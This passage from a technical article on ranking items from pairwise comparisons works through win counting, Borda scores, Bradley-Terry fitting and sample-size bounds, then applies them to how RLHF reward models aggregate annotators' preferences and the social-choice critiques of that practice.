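When each bundle has two items and all items appear equally often, ranking by Borda score is the same as ranking by number of wins. Much of the theory for this case aims to recover the complete order or identify exactly the best few items, which is harder than recovering a high fraction of the pairwise orderings.

### The chance of beating a random opponent

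Let M(i, j) be the probability that item i wins a comparison with item j. Shah and Wainwright (2018), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, rank the items by

τ(i) = (1/n) · Σ M(i, j),

where the sum runs over all n items and M(i, i) counts as 1/2. This is the chance that i beats an item drawn at random from the list, or its expected win rate. If workers compare enough randomly chosen pairs, each item's share of wins approaches τ, so win counting ends up with the order of τ.

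That order is the true one under strong stochastic transitivity. This condition means that if i ranks above j in the true order, then M(i, l) ≥ M(j, l) for every opponent l, so the better item does at least as well against everybody. Adding up over l gives τ(i) ≥ τ(j). The condition holds in the Bradley-Terry model, where each item has a strength w and

M(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w(i) − w(j)))).

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the better item of each pair wins more than half the time, which does not guarantee that counting wins recovers the correct order. For the three items with unequal noise in the previous section, τ(A) is 0.57 and τ(B) is 0.66, even though A beats B 52 per cent of the time.

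Shah and Wainwright avoid the problem by defining the true order as the order of τ. Their results therefore hold for any probabilities M, but they apply to the true order in the usual sense only when it matches the order of τ.

### The gap that guarantees success

In Shah and Wainwright's random design, every pair of items gets r trials, and a comparison takes place in each trial with probability p. (Here p has nothing to do with a worker's accuracy.) An item takes part in about npr comparisons on average. The goal is to find the s items with the highest τ, the top-s set. Suppose that the gap between the s-th and the next value of τ is at least

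8 · √(log n / (npr)),

with the natural logarithm. Then the s items with the most wins are the right ones, except with probability at most n^(−14).

The proof compares one item a from the top-s set with one item b from outside it. If the gap is Δ, then a is ahead by at least npr · Δ wins on average. The difference between their wins is a sum of independent terms, one for each trial of each pair, and its variance is less than npr(2 − Δ). Bernstein's inequality then shows that b catches up with a with probability at most

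exp(−npr · Δ² / (4 − 2Δ/3)).

With the required gap, the probability of misordering a given pair (a, b) is at most n^(−16). There are fewer than n² such pairs, so the top-s set is wrong with probability at most n^(−14). A ranking is correct if its top-s set is correct for every s. If all neighbouring gaps are large enough, adding the error probabilities over the fewer than n values of s shows that the complete order is correct except with probability at most n^(−13).

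Bernstein's inequality matters here because most trials may contain no comparison. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a full range of 1 in every trial, however rarely a comparison takes place, and its exponent is about 4p times Bernstein's. It therefore requires about a quarter as many comparisons as Bernstein's at p = 1, but about 25 times as many at p = 0.01.

Shah and Wainwright also prove that no method can do much better. If the gap is only one seventh of √(log n / (npr)), then for some probabilities M every method gets the top-s set wrong with probability at least 1/7. This holds for n ≥ 7 and npr ≥ (log n)/2, even if the method may assume a Bradley-Terry model. The proof uses n − s + 1 cases in which the top set has the same s − 1 items and only its last member varies. Members beat non-members with probability 1/2 + Δ, and in all other comparisons each item wins with probability 1/2.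 By Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, a method cannot reliably pick out the right case until the data contain about as much information as it takes to specify the last member.

### What this means for 100 items

The number of comparisons depends on the squares of the constants 8 and 1/7, so the two results differ by a factor of 3,136. For 100 items and a gap of 0.1, the sufficient condition requires about 29,500 comparisons per item, while the impossibility result only rules out recovery with about 9 or fewer.

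Much of the 29,500 is needed only to guarantee a failure probability of at most 10^(−28), which is far stricter than necessary. Shah and Wainwright mention that a constant of 4 instead of 8 still keeps the failure probability below n^(−2). The table includes two more estimates for the easier task of finding only the best item, assuming that it beats every other item with probability 0.6 and that the others are equally good.

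| 100 items, gap of 0.1 | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|
| Theorem, failure at most 10^(−28) | 29,500 |
| Constant 4, failure at most 1 in 10,000 | 7,400 |
| Best item only, Bernstein, failure at most 1% | 3,600 |
| Best item only, normal approximation, failure about 1% | 1,500 |
| Every method fails at least 1 time in 7 on some M | up to 9 |

Recovering a complete order takes far more comparisons. With 100 items, the 99 gaps between neighbouring scores add up to at most 0.99, so the smallest is at most 0.01. For a gap of 0.01, the condition requires about 2.9 million comparisons per item, or 147 million in total. All gaps can equal 0.01 only if the better item always wins, in which case comparing every pair once, or 99 comparisons per item, would determine the order. If workers choose the better item of every pair 75 per cent of the time, all gaps shrink to 0.005 and the condition requires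 11.8 million comparisons per item.

Some of these comparisons are unavoidable when neighbouring items are nearly equal. Shah and Wainwright show this with a model where an item's chance of winning rises by a small constant Δ for each place it ranks above its opponent. For 100 items, their proof allows Δ up to about 0.0011. At that value, the better of two neighbours wins about 50.1 per cent of the time, and no method can guarantee the complete order with fewer than about 45,000 comparisons per item.

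Finding the top s items takes far fewer comparisons if a few mistakes are allowed. Shah and Wainwright prove that if the set may contain up to h wrong items, only the gap between the items ranked s − h and s + h + 1 has to meet the condition. If neighbours are 0.005 apart, the sufficient condition for finding the top ten exactly is 11.8 million comparisons per item. With two wrong items allowed, the relevant gap is between the 8th and 13th items, which is five times as wide, so the condition falls to about 470,000.

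### Most pairs, without a minimum gap

The recovered fraction does not depend on any particular gap, because mistakes between near neighbours affect few pairs. *Statistical inference of a ranked community in a directed graph* (Kunisky, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) determines how accurate comparisons must be for this goal. In its model, workers compare every pair once and choose the better item with probability 1/2 + q, whatever the distance between the two. Neighbouring values of τ are then 2q/n apart.

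If q shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the list grows, the share of pairs that win counting gets wrong tends to zero. If q is of order 1/√n, no method can achieve this, but win counting still beats guessing. If q shrinks faster than 1/√n, no method beats guessing by a fixed margin.

A normal approximation shows why 1/√n is the threshold. Two items that are a share d of the list apart differ by 2qdn wins on average, and the standard deviation of this difference is about √(n/2). Averaging over all pairs, as in the formula for peer grading, gives

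share of wrong pairs ≈ 0.28 · √(1 − 4q²) / (q√n).

When workers are right 75 per cent of the time and each pair is compared once, win counting recovers the correct order of about 90 per cent of pairs for 100 items, with 99 comparisons per item. For 10,000 items, with 9,999 comparisons per item, it recovers about 99 per cent.

Kunisky and colleagues' bound on the share of wrong pairs also contains the factor exp(−q²n), which cannot be right when q is fixed. Swapping two neighbours in the true order changes the distribution of only one comparison, so every method gets them wrong with probability at least 1/2 − q. The expected share of wrong pairs is therefore at least (1 − 2q)/n, which does not shrink exponentially. The threshold does not need the extra factor, and the rest of the bound agrees with the normal approximation.

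They also show that the win order fits the data well. Finding the order that agrees with the most comparisons is intractable in general. But when q is well above 1/√n, the win order's agreements very probably exceed its disagreements by almost as much as the best order's do.

### Easy opponents

These results assume that each item's opponents are a fair sample. Win counting can fail when one item meets mostly weak opponents and another meets mostly strong ones. Shah and Wainwright simulated this with a best item of strength 1 and a second-best item of strength 0.9, where item i beat item j with probability M(i, j) = (1 + w(i) − w(j))/2. They gave strength 0.7 to items that met the best item more often than they met the second-best, and 0.1 to items that met the second-best more often. The second-best item therefore won more easily, and win counting proved sensitive to the imbalance.

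The possible corrections can be compared on a small example. Four items have the true order A, B, C, D, and their Bradley-Terry strengths exp(w) have the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, so A beats B with odds of 2 to 1. Workers compare A with B 30 times, and A wins 20. A beats C in 4 of 5 comparisons, B beats C in 4 of 6, and C beats D in 40 of 60. Nobody compares D with A or B.

| Item | Wins | Comparisons | Win rate | Average over opponents | Least squares | Fitted strength |
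|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 35 | 69% | 73% | 0.48 | 8 |
| B | 14 | 36 | 39% | 50% | 0.15 | 4 |
| C | 43 | 71 | 61% | 40% | −0.15 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 60 | 33% | 33% | −0.48 | 1 |

Ranking by raw wins gives the order C, A, D, B, which gets three of the six pairs wrong because C and D appear most often. Dividing wins by comparisons corrects for this and gives A, C, B, D. B still ranks below C because most of B's comparisons were against A and most of C's were against D.

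The fifth column gives each item's matrix Borda score, the unweighted average of its win rates against each opponent, so 60 comparisons with D count the same as 6 with B. If workers compare every pair, this score estimates τ directly, however unevenly they spread the comparisons. If some pairs are missing, it still depends on which pairs were compared. In the example it gives the right order, but without the five comparisons between A and C, items B and C would tie at 50 per cent.

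Rajkumar and Agarwal proved in 2014 that matrix Borda converges to the true order for data from a Bradley-Terry model or from what they call low-noise models. Shah and Wainwright describe low noise as meaning that the better item of each pair wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ. This margin is not enough on its own, because the three items with unequal noise satisfy it with γ = 0.02, yet their values of τ are in the wrong order.

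### Correcting for the strength of opponents

Borda counting requires complete and balanced data, according to Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*. HodgeRank, a method from 2011, extends it to incomplete data. It gives every item a rating x and records each comparison of i with j as y = 1 if i wins and y = −1 if j wins. It then chooses the ratings that minimise the sum of

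(y − (x(i) − x(j)))²

over all comparisons. Setting the derivative for item i to zero gives

x(i) = average rating of i's opponents + (wins − losses)/comparisons,

where an opponent counts once for every meeting. This is one equation per item, and together they determine the ratings up to a common constant if the comparisons connect all the items.

In the example, B has 14 wins and 22 losses, so its second term is −8/36, or −0.22. But its opponents' average rating is 0.38, because 30 of its 36 comparisons were against A, so B's rating is 0.15. C's second term is 0.21, but its opponents' average rating is −0.36. The corrected order is A, B, C, D.

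If workers compare every pair equally often, item i's opponents are all the other items. HodgeRank's ratings add up to zero, so the average rating of those opponents is −x(i)/(n − 1). The rating x(i) is then proportional to the item's wins minus losses, so HodgeRank gives the same order as counting wins.

A fitted Bradley-Terry model corrects for opponents in a similar way. Maximum likelihood finds the strengths at which every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For C, the strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1 predict 5 × 0.2 = 1 win over A, 6 × 1/3 = 2 over B and 60 × 2/3 = 40 over D, which add up to its actual 43 wins. The fit is perfect because the win proportions in the example exactly follow a Bradley-Terry model.

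Real data may not follow such a model. Shah and Wainwright compared win counting with Spectral MLE, a method for fitting Bradley-Terry strengths, on 500 simulated items with a balanced design. Both methods found the top 125 items every time when the data came from a Bradley-Terry model. After they added a single outlier that always beat the first quarter of the items and always lost to the rest, win counting still succeeded every time, but Spectral MLE could no longer identify the top set. Spectral MLE also often failed when the data mixed two groups of people with opposite preferences.

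Win counting also did better than Spectral MLE on real answers. In one experiment, 64 Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two microscope images showed fewer cells, and they were wrong 9.8 per cent of the time on average. Each worker got the 23 images in a random order and compared them in consecutive pairs, so each saw every image but one exactly once and the comparisons were almost perfectly balanced. Win counting put fewer images in the wrong half of the ranking. With unbalanced data, an organiser has to weigh the risk that a method like Spectral MLE assumes the wrong model against the fact that win counting ignores how uneven the opponents are.

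### Fixed graphs, placed badly or at random

Sometimes the organiser cannot choose which pairs workers compare. In *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) study what can be learned from a fixed pattern of comparisons when an adversary assigns the items to positions in it. If the data follow a Bradley-Terry model, any connected pattern is enough to recover all the strengths, given unlimited comparisons. Under strong stochastic transitivity alone, many connected patterns fail no matter how often workers repeat the comparisons.

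Suppose 100 items are split into two halves, and workers compare each item only with the 50 in the other half. The better item wins each comparison with probability 75 per cent, and an adversary puts the 50 best items in one half. Within each half, every item then has the same chance of beating each opponent, so the data contain no information about the order. The 2,450 pairs within the halves, out of 4,950 in total, can only be guessed, so no method can recover more than about 75 per cent of all pairs on average. In a Bradley-Terry model, better items would beat the same opponents more often, so comparisons with the other half would reveal the order.

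If the organiser places the items in the two halves at random, the problem almost disappears. Two items in the same half are then indistinguishable only if no item from the other half lies between them in the true order. This is true of about 2 per cent of all pairs, so unlimited comparisons recover about 99 per cent of the pairwise orderings.

Pananjady and colleagues prove a general guarantee for sorting by win rate under random placement. Suppose the better item always wins with probability 1/2 + λ, and item i has d(i) different opponents, each met once. The expected share of wrong pairs is then at most a constant times

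(1/λ) · the average of 1/√d(i).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the random draw of opponents and once to the workers' mistakes. The bound depends only on how many opponents each item has, not on how the comparisons connect the items, so two separate groups with every pair compared inside each group get the same guarantee as a connected pattern with the same numbers of opponents. This agrees with the simulations of separate groups in peer grading, where each item has d = k(k − 1) opponents and 1/√d is approximately the familiar 1/k.

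The average of 1/√d is higher when comparisons are spread unevenly. Suppose 500 of 1,000 items are all compared with each other, and the other 500 form a chain in which each item is compared only with its two neighbours. The average is 0.38, mostly because of the chain. Spreading the same 125,000 or so comparisons evenly would give each item about 250 opponents and lower the average to 0.06.

### From pairs to longer lists

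Win counting splits a longer ranking into separate pairs, whereas the Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry strengths to whole rankings. It fills the places from the top, choosing each item from those remaining with probability proportional to its strength. With two items, it is the Bradley-Terry model.

Models can predict better when fitted to whole rankings than when fitted to pairs extracted from them. In *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons*, Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi (2025) found this for Plackett-Luce models fitted to contests with more than two participants and tested on held-out contests.

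Longer lists also reduce the number of rankings needed. *ONEBench to Test Them All*, a 2024 paper on merging rankings of AI models, reports that under the Plackett-Luce model, when each ranking covers k randomly chosen items out of n, at least on the order of n/k rankings are necessary and on the order of (n log n)/k are sufficient. For 100 items and k = 6, these expressions are about 17 and 77, but the unknown constants could make the actual numbers much larger. The strengths are identifiable only if a directed path of comparisons links all the items.

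Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, drop the strengths. Their method looks for the order that agrees best with all the workers' pairwise relations. If every worker ranks every item, this is the Kemeny rule. Workers may differ in accuracy and rank different numbers of items, but each must be more likely than not to put the better item of any pair first. The example with three items and unequal noise meets this condition, so with enough data the method finds the order A, B, C, which win counting gets wrong.

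If workers compare random pairs, with d comparisons per item, Zhang and Chen's bound on the share of wrong pairs is of the order of

log n / (d · g²),

where g is the smallest margin by which a better item's chance of winning exceeds the worse item's. The bound falls like 1/d, while the guarantee for win rates falls only like 1/√d. With d = k(k − 1), the difference is the same as between the 1/k² that Caragiannis and colleagues conjectured for random serial dictatorship and Borda's 1/k. The drawback is computation, since finding the best order exactly is NP-hard, and Zhang and Chen use an approximate algorithm in practice.

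## Human preference data for AI models

Chatbot developers collect large numbers of pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the items are the possible answers to one prompt, and the workers are the annotators.

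### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of the previous section, with an answer's reward r as its strength, so an annotator prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, which means minimising the sum over all choices of

log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

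A choice costs 0.13 if the winner's reward is 2 points higher and 2.13 if it is 2 points lower.

Annotators sometimes rank several answers at once. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often split such rankings into pairs. A ranking of four answers becomes six comparisons, of which the top answer wins three and the last wins none. The fitting procedure treats the six comparisons as separate choices, so one person's ranking of four counts six times as much as another person's single comparison.

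### Why the fit orders answers by Borda count

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality and differ only by chance. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what the fit produces when this assumption is false. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is not available to the reward model, such as the annotator's income, her values or the instructions she received. They proved that the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative, which is the τ of the previous section.

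The proof is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and suppose that there are very many choices, spread equally over all pairs. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. For answer a this gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over all other answers b. This is the match between expected and actual wins from the previous section. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides, for a against itself, turns the left side into f(r(a)), with

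f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)),

now summed over all the answers. The function f is the same for every answer, and it increases with t. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

The argument does not depend on why people chose as they did. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for expected wins to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate tournament players, though he assumed that a single set of strengths had generated the results.

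A five-person example from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, shows the theorem at work. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so Borda puts red first. Solving the equations for the Bradley-Terry rewards gives these shares:

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted model |
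|---|---|---|
| Red preferred to blue | 40% | 57.6% |
| Blue preferred to green | 60% | 77.6% |
| Red preferred to green | 100% | 82.4% |

Red's two shares add up to 140 per cent in both columns, as the equation requires. But the fitted model ranks red above blue, although most of the five people prefer blue. Reinforcement learning can then enlarge a small difference in reward. In its idealised form, it multiplies the chatbot's original probability of each answer by exp(s · r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of the training. Red's reward exceeds blue's by only 0.31, but at s = 10, a chatbot that originally said red and blue equally often will say red 21 times as often as blue.

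The theorem makes two assumptions that do not hold in real training. One is that every answer's reward can take any value, but an actual reward model computes rewards for all answers to all prompts from the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are linear in fixed features of the answers, and points out that no such rule can reproduce Borda in general. If every voter prefers one answer to another, Borda never ranks the preferred answer lower, but a fitted linear reward can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with six answers in which the fit does not rank a unanimously preferred answer above the alternative, although a linear reward exists that matches the majority on every pair.

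Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study the numerical description of an answer that a model uses to compute the reward. A coarse description merges answers that people can tell apart, while a finer one separates them but exposes more disagreements that no single list of rewards can fit. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest for a description of intermediate size.

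### Uneven sampling changes the order

The other assumption is that every pair comes up equally often. If developers draw the two answers of each pair independently, but some answers more often than others, the proof still works with a weighted Borda count, in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it is drawn. In the colour example, red's weighted count exceeds blue's by 0.5g − 0.1, where g is green's share of the draws. The table splits the remaining draws equally between red and blue.

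| Green's share of draws | Red's count | Blue's count | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.5% | 55.5% | blue |
| 20% | 56.0% | 56.0% | tie |
| 33% | 63.3% | 56.7% | red |
| 50% | 72.5% | 57.5% | red |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Green affects the result because everyone ranks it below red but only three of five rank it below blue, so comparisons with green help red more than blue.

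Developers can also choose which pairs to compare, for example by asking more often about answers that seem close. If annotators compare red with blue more than twice as often as they compare either with green, the fit puts blue first. In general, no Borda count describes the result of such sampling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the theorem to this case. They apply this point to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry ratings to users' votes between chatbots and shows new and highly ranked models more often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes RLHF's dependence on which pairs the dataset contains as a key limitation.

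### More labels or more people

With a finite number of annotators, the Borda counts in the data differ from those of the population. Gölz and colleagues bound the difference for a single prompt with n possible answers. Each of N annotators, drawn at random from the population, labels d pairs. Both answers in a pair come independently from the same distribution, in which the rarest answer has probability μ. An answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Then, for any δ of at least 2n · exp(−Ndμ/8), all n scores are within a constant times

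√( log(n/δ) / (N · min{1, dμ²}) ) + n · log(n/δ) / (Nμ)

of their population values, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality for the number of wins and a similar bound for the number of comparisons. It needs no martingale, because the annotators are independent of one another.

The number of labels per person, d, appears in this error bound only inside the minimum. Until dμ² reaches 1, doubling d reduces the square-root term as much as doubling N. Beyond that point, more labels from the same people do not lower the bound. If all answers are equally likely, μ is 1/n, so that point is d = n², or 100 pairs per person for ten answers. The other term does not contain d, so only adding people can reduce it.

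A direct calculation of the variance explains why, and shows that the benefit can fade much earlier than the bound suggests. Take ten answers and pairs drawn at random. Let V be the variance, from person to person, of the share of comparisons that an answer would win if one person judged every pair. If p is the answer's score in the population and K = 2d/n is the average number of times each annotator sees it, its score in the data has a variance of about

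( V + (p(1 − p) − 2V/n) / K ) / N.

Increasing d removes the second part but leaves V/N. The table compares an answer that half the population ranks first and the other half ranks last with one that everyone ranks fifth.

| Annotators | Pairs each | Total labels | Error if opinions are split | Error if everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 11.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 5.5 points | 2.5 points |
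| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The errors are standard deviations in percentage points. When people agree, the error depends only on the total number of labels, but when they disagree, 2,000 labels from 2,000 people give a much smaller error than 10,000 labels from 100 people.

If each annotator ranks all ten answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without unknown constants. The share of the other nine answers that an annotator ranks below a given answer lies between 0 and 1, so about 1,200 annotators are enough to bring all ten average scores within 5 percentage points of the population's, with 95 per cent probability.

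### Noise and disagreement

These bounds guarantee that the Borda order in the data approaches the Borda order of the population as the sample grows, but not that the population wants that order. Peer grading has a true order to recover, but people with different preferences may not share one.

Suppose a large population divides like the five people, with 40 per cent ranking red, green, blue and 60 per cent ranking blue, red, green. If 300 randomly chosen people rank the three colours, Borda has about a 99 per cent chance of putting red first. A simple vote between red and blue in the same sample has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of choosing blue. A larger sample makes both results more certain, so the two methods still choose different colours.

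Developers may not even be able to tell from pairwise data which situation they are in. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each annotator gives one label, a population in which everyone is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart.

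Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden disagreement in a dataset they knew contained it. In HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot comparisons published by Anthropic, annotators judged one half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the pairs is not told which criterion the annotator used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model that gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single number, then measured how much of the variation in those values the answers explained. With one version of the method, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but 53 per cent for the two combined.

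The mixture had practical effects when the team tested ordinary reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful answer 52.4 per cent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on both 25.1 per cent. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises disputed answers, cut the last figure to 13.4 per cent with the better version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

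### Objections to Borda, and the case for it

Blue is the first choice of three of the five people, so it beats every other colour in a direct vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a chatbot should answer blue, and that RLHF is at fault if the chatbot answers red. They also object to the influence of green. With only red and blue, blue wins by 3 to 2, but adding green, which all five people rank below red, reverses the result.

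Near-duplicates are a special case of this problem, and language models often produce them by rewording the same answer. Suppose the candidates are red, three paraphrases of red, blue and green, and annotators choose between the red versions at random. Green then makes up only one sixth of the draws. Red's count is 56.7 per cent and blue's is 58.3, so the extra copies push red out of first place. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved in 2025 that the standard fit has this weakness. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, and how well it works depends on how similarity is measured.

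Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the three supporters of blue pretend to prefer green to red, blue keeps its 6 wins, green rises to 5 and red falls to 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this weakness and two others: averaging can dilute what a large group strongly prefers, and it can smooth away rare but important preferences.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, US aid for students with low incomes. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of usefulness from reading about the grant, while the others gain 10, mentioning it raises average usefulness by 1.2 points. But 80 per cent of users vote against mentioning it, and with only these two options, the Borda count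 gives the same ranking as the majority vote.

Changing the voting rule does not solve this problem. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that has learned several strategies and must use the same one for three kinds of question. Suppose strategy A is worth 1 on two kinds and 0 on the third, B is worth 1 only on the third, and C is worth 0.9 on all three. C has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for A, but it is second best every time, so Borda gives it 3 points and A 4. The paper proves that for some goals, any training method that uses only preferences, even unlimited ones without errors, gives a result worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least like the square root of the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks such as research reports need people to score results instead of only comparing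 them.

Gölz and colleagues obtained milder limits by assuming that people sometimes choose the worse option, and do so more often when the difference is small. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average usefulness to the average usefulness a method achieves. If someone who finds one answer perfect and another worthless still picks the worthless one 1 per cent of the time, no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.3 when there are many answers. By the paper's formulas, Borda's worst-case distortion is between 3.1 and 5.5.

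The results are worse when training must keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as it does in practice. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially as people's choices become more consistent. This happens when the comparisons mostly involve answers that the chatbot hardly ever gives, because the fit becomes accurate for those answers and inaccurate for the ones it usually gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply, finds that RLHF is nearly as useful on average as the best possible method if the training pairs come from the chatbot's own distribution of answers. The loss is moderate unless the mismatch between the training pairs and that distribution is extreme.

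Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours answers acceptable to all groups over answers that a narrow majority supports and others strongly oppose. In the colour example, everybody ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Borda may be the better choice for a system with a very broad public, though critics reply that it rewards bland answers. Borda also resists errors, as the food donation system showed when models had to predict each voter's ranking.

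### Proposed replacements

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose the maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability. The probabilities are set so that no other lottery beats it on average when people compare an answer drawn from each. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, so in the example the chatbot always answers blue, and the two people who put blue last always get their last choice. If three answers form a cycle with equally strong majorities, each gets a probability of one third. The three would tie under Borda, and chance in the training would push the chatbot towards one of them.

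*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a preference cycle exists whenever no answer beats all the others. Cycles can also exist among the lower-ranked answers when one answer does beat all the others.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards the maximal lottery by having it compete against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method attains the best possible worst-case distortion, even when the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour. Exact copies of an answer do not affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* also treats training as a game, but the players move in turn.

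Other proposals aim to represent a divided population instead of finding a single winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a chatbot whose answers reflect the sizes of the groups that support them. Its method has an adjustable parameter and ranks all answers as the majority does only in the limit of very large parameter values. Halpern and colleagues describe training several reward models, each internally consistent, whose combined choices match the observed shares. In the colour example, two models with weights of 40 and 60 per cent would match those shares exactly.

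Developers who want to keep a single reward can change how they fit it. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that the fitted reward respects both unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities.

### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, seem to contradict the whole argument. They accept that, in general, RLHF violates almost all the basic requirements of voting theory, but find that it meets some of them under mild conditions. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities and picks Condorcet winners if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

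Both results can hold, because with one label per pair, that label is the majority. If the labels on all pairs of n answers contain no cycles, the top answer has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on. Ranking the answers by wins then reproduces every label, so Borda and the majority agree.

But each label is only one person's opinion. If a separately drawn member of the 40/60 population labels each pair of colours, red always beats green. Blue beats both others with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. Red comes first with probability 40 per cent, and in the remaining 24 per cent of cases the labels form a circle. The fit agrees with the labels whenever they don't form a circle, but the labels often disagree with the population's majority. When a reward model pools labels from many similar prompts that it cannot tell apart, the shares return to 40 and 60 per cent, and Borda again conflicts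 with the majority.

Collecting several labels per pair would bring the data closer to the population's opinion. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers keep only the majority winner among each pair's annotators. Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to such data ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. With enough annotators, this ranking puts blue first. The table assumes separate, randomly chosen annotators for each pair.

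| Annotators per pair | Majority label favours blue over red | Blue wins both its contests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 68% | 47% |
| 25 | 85% | 72% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

A majority vote thus changes the voting rule as well as reducing noise. It also discards the difference between a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote, which Borda uses and which is the only sign of disagreement in the data.

Halpern and colleagues describe the comparisons behind real systems as sparse and the annotators as a small subset of the people whose views matter, but they do not report how many annotators judge each pair or how many pairs any two annotators have in common. Both numbers affect which result applies. Estimating the share of people behind each choice requires repeated labels, and determining whether 2,000 pooled labels came from 2,000 people or from 100 requires a record of who gave each label.
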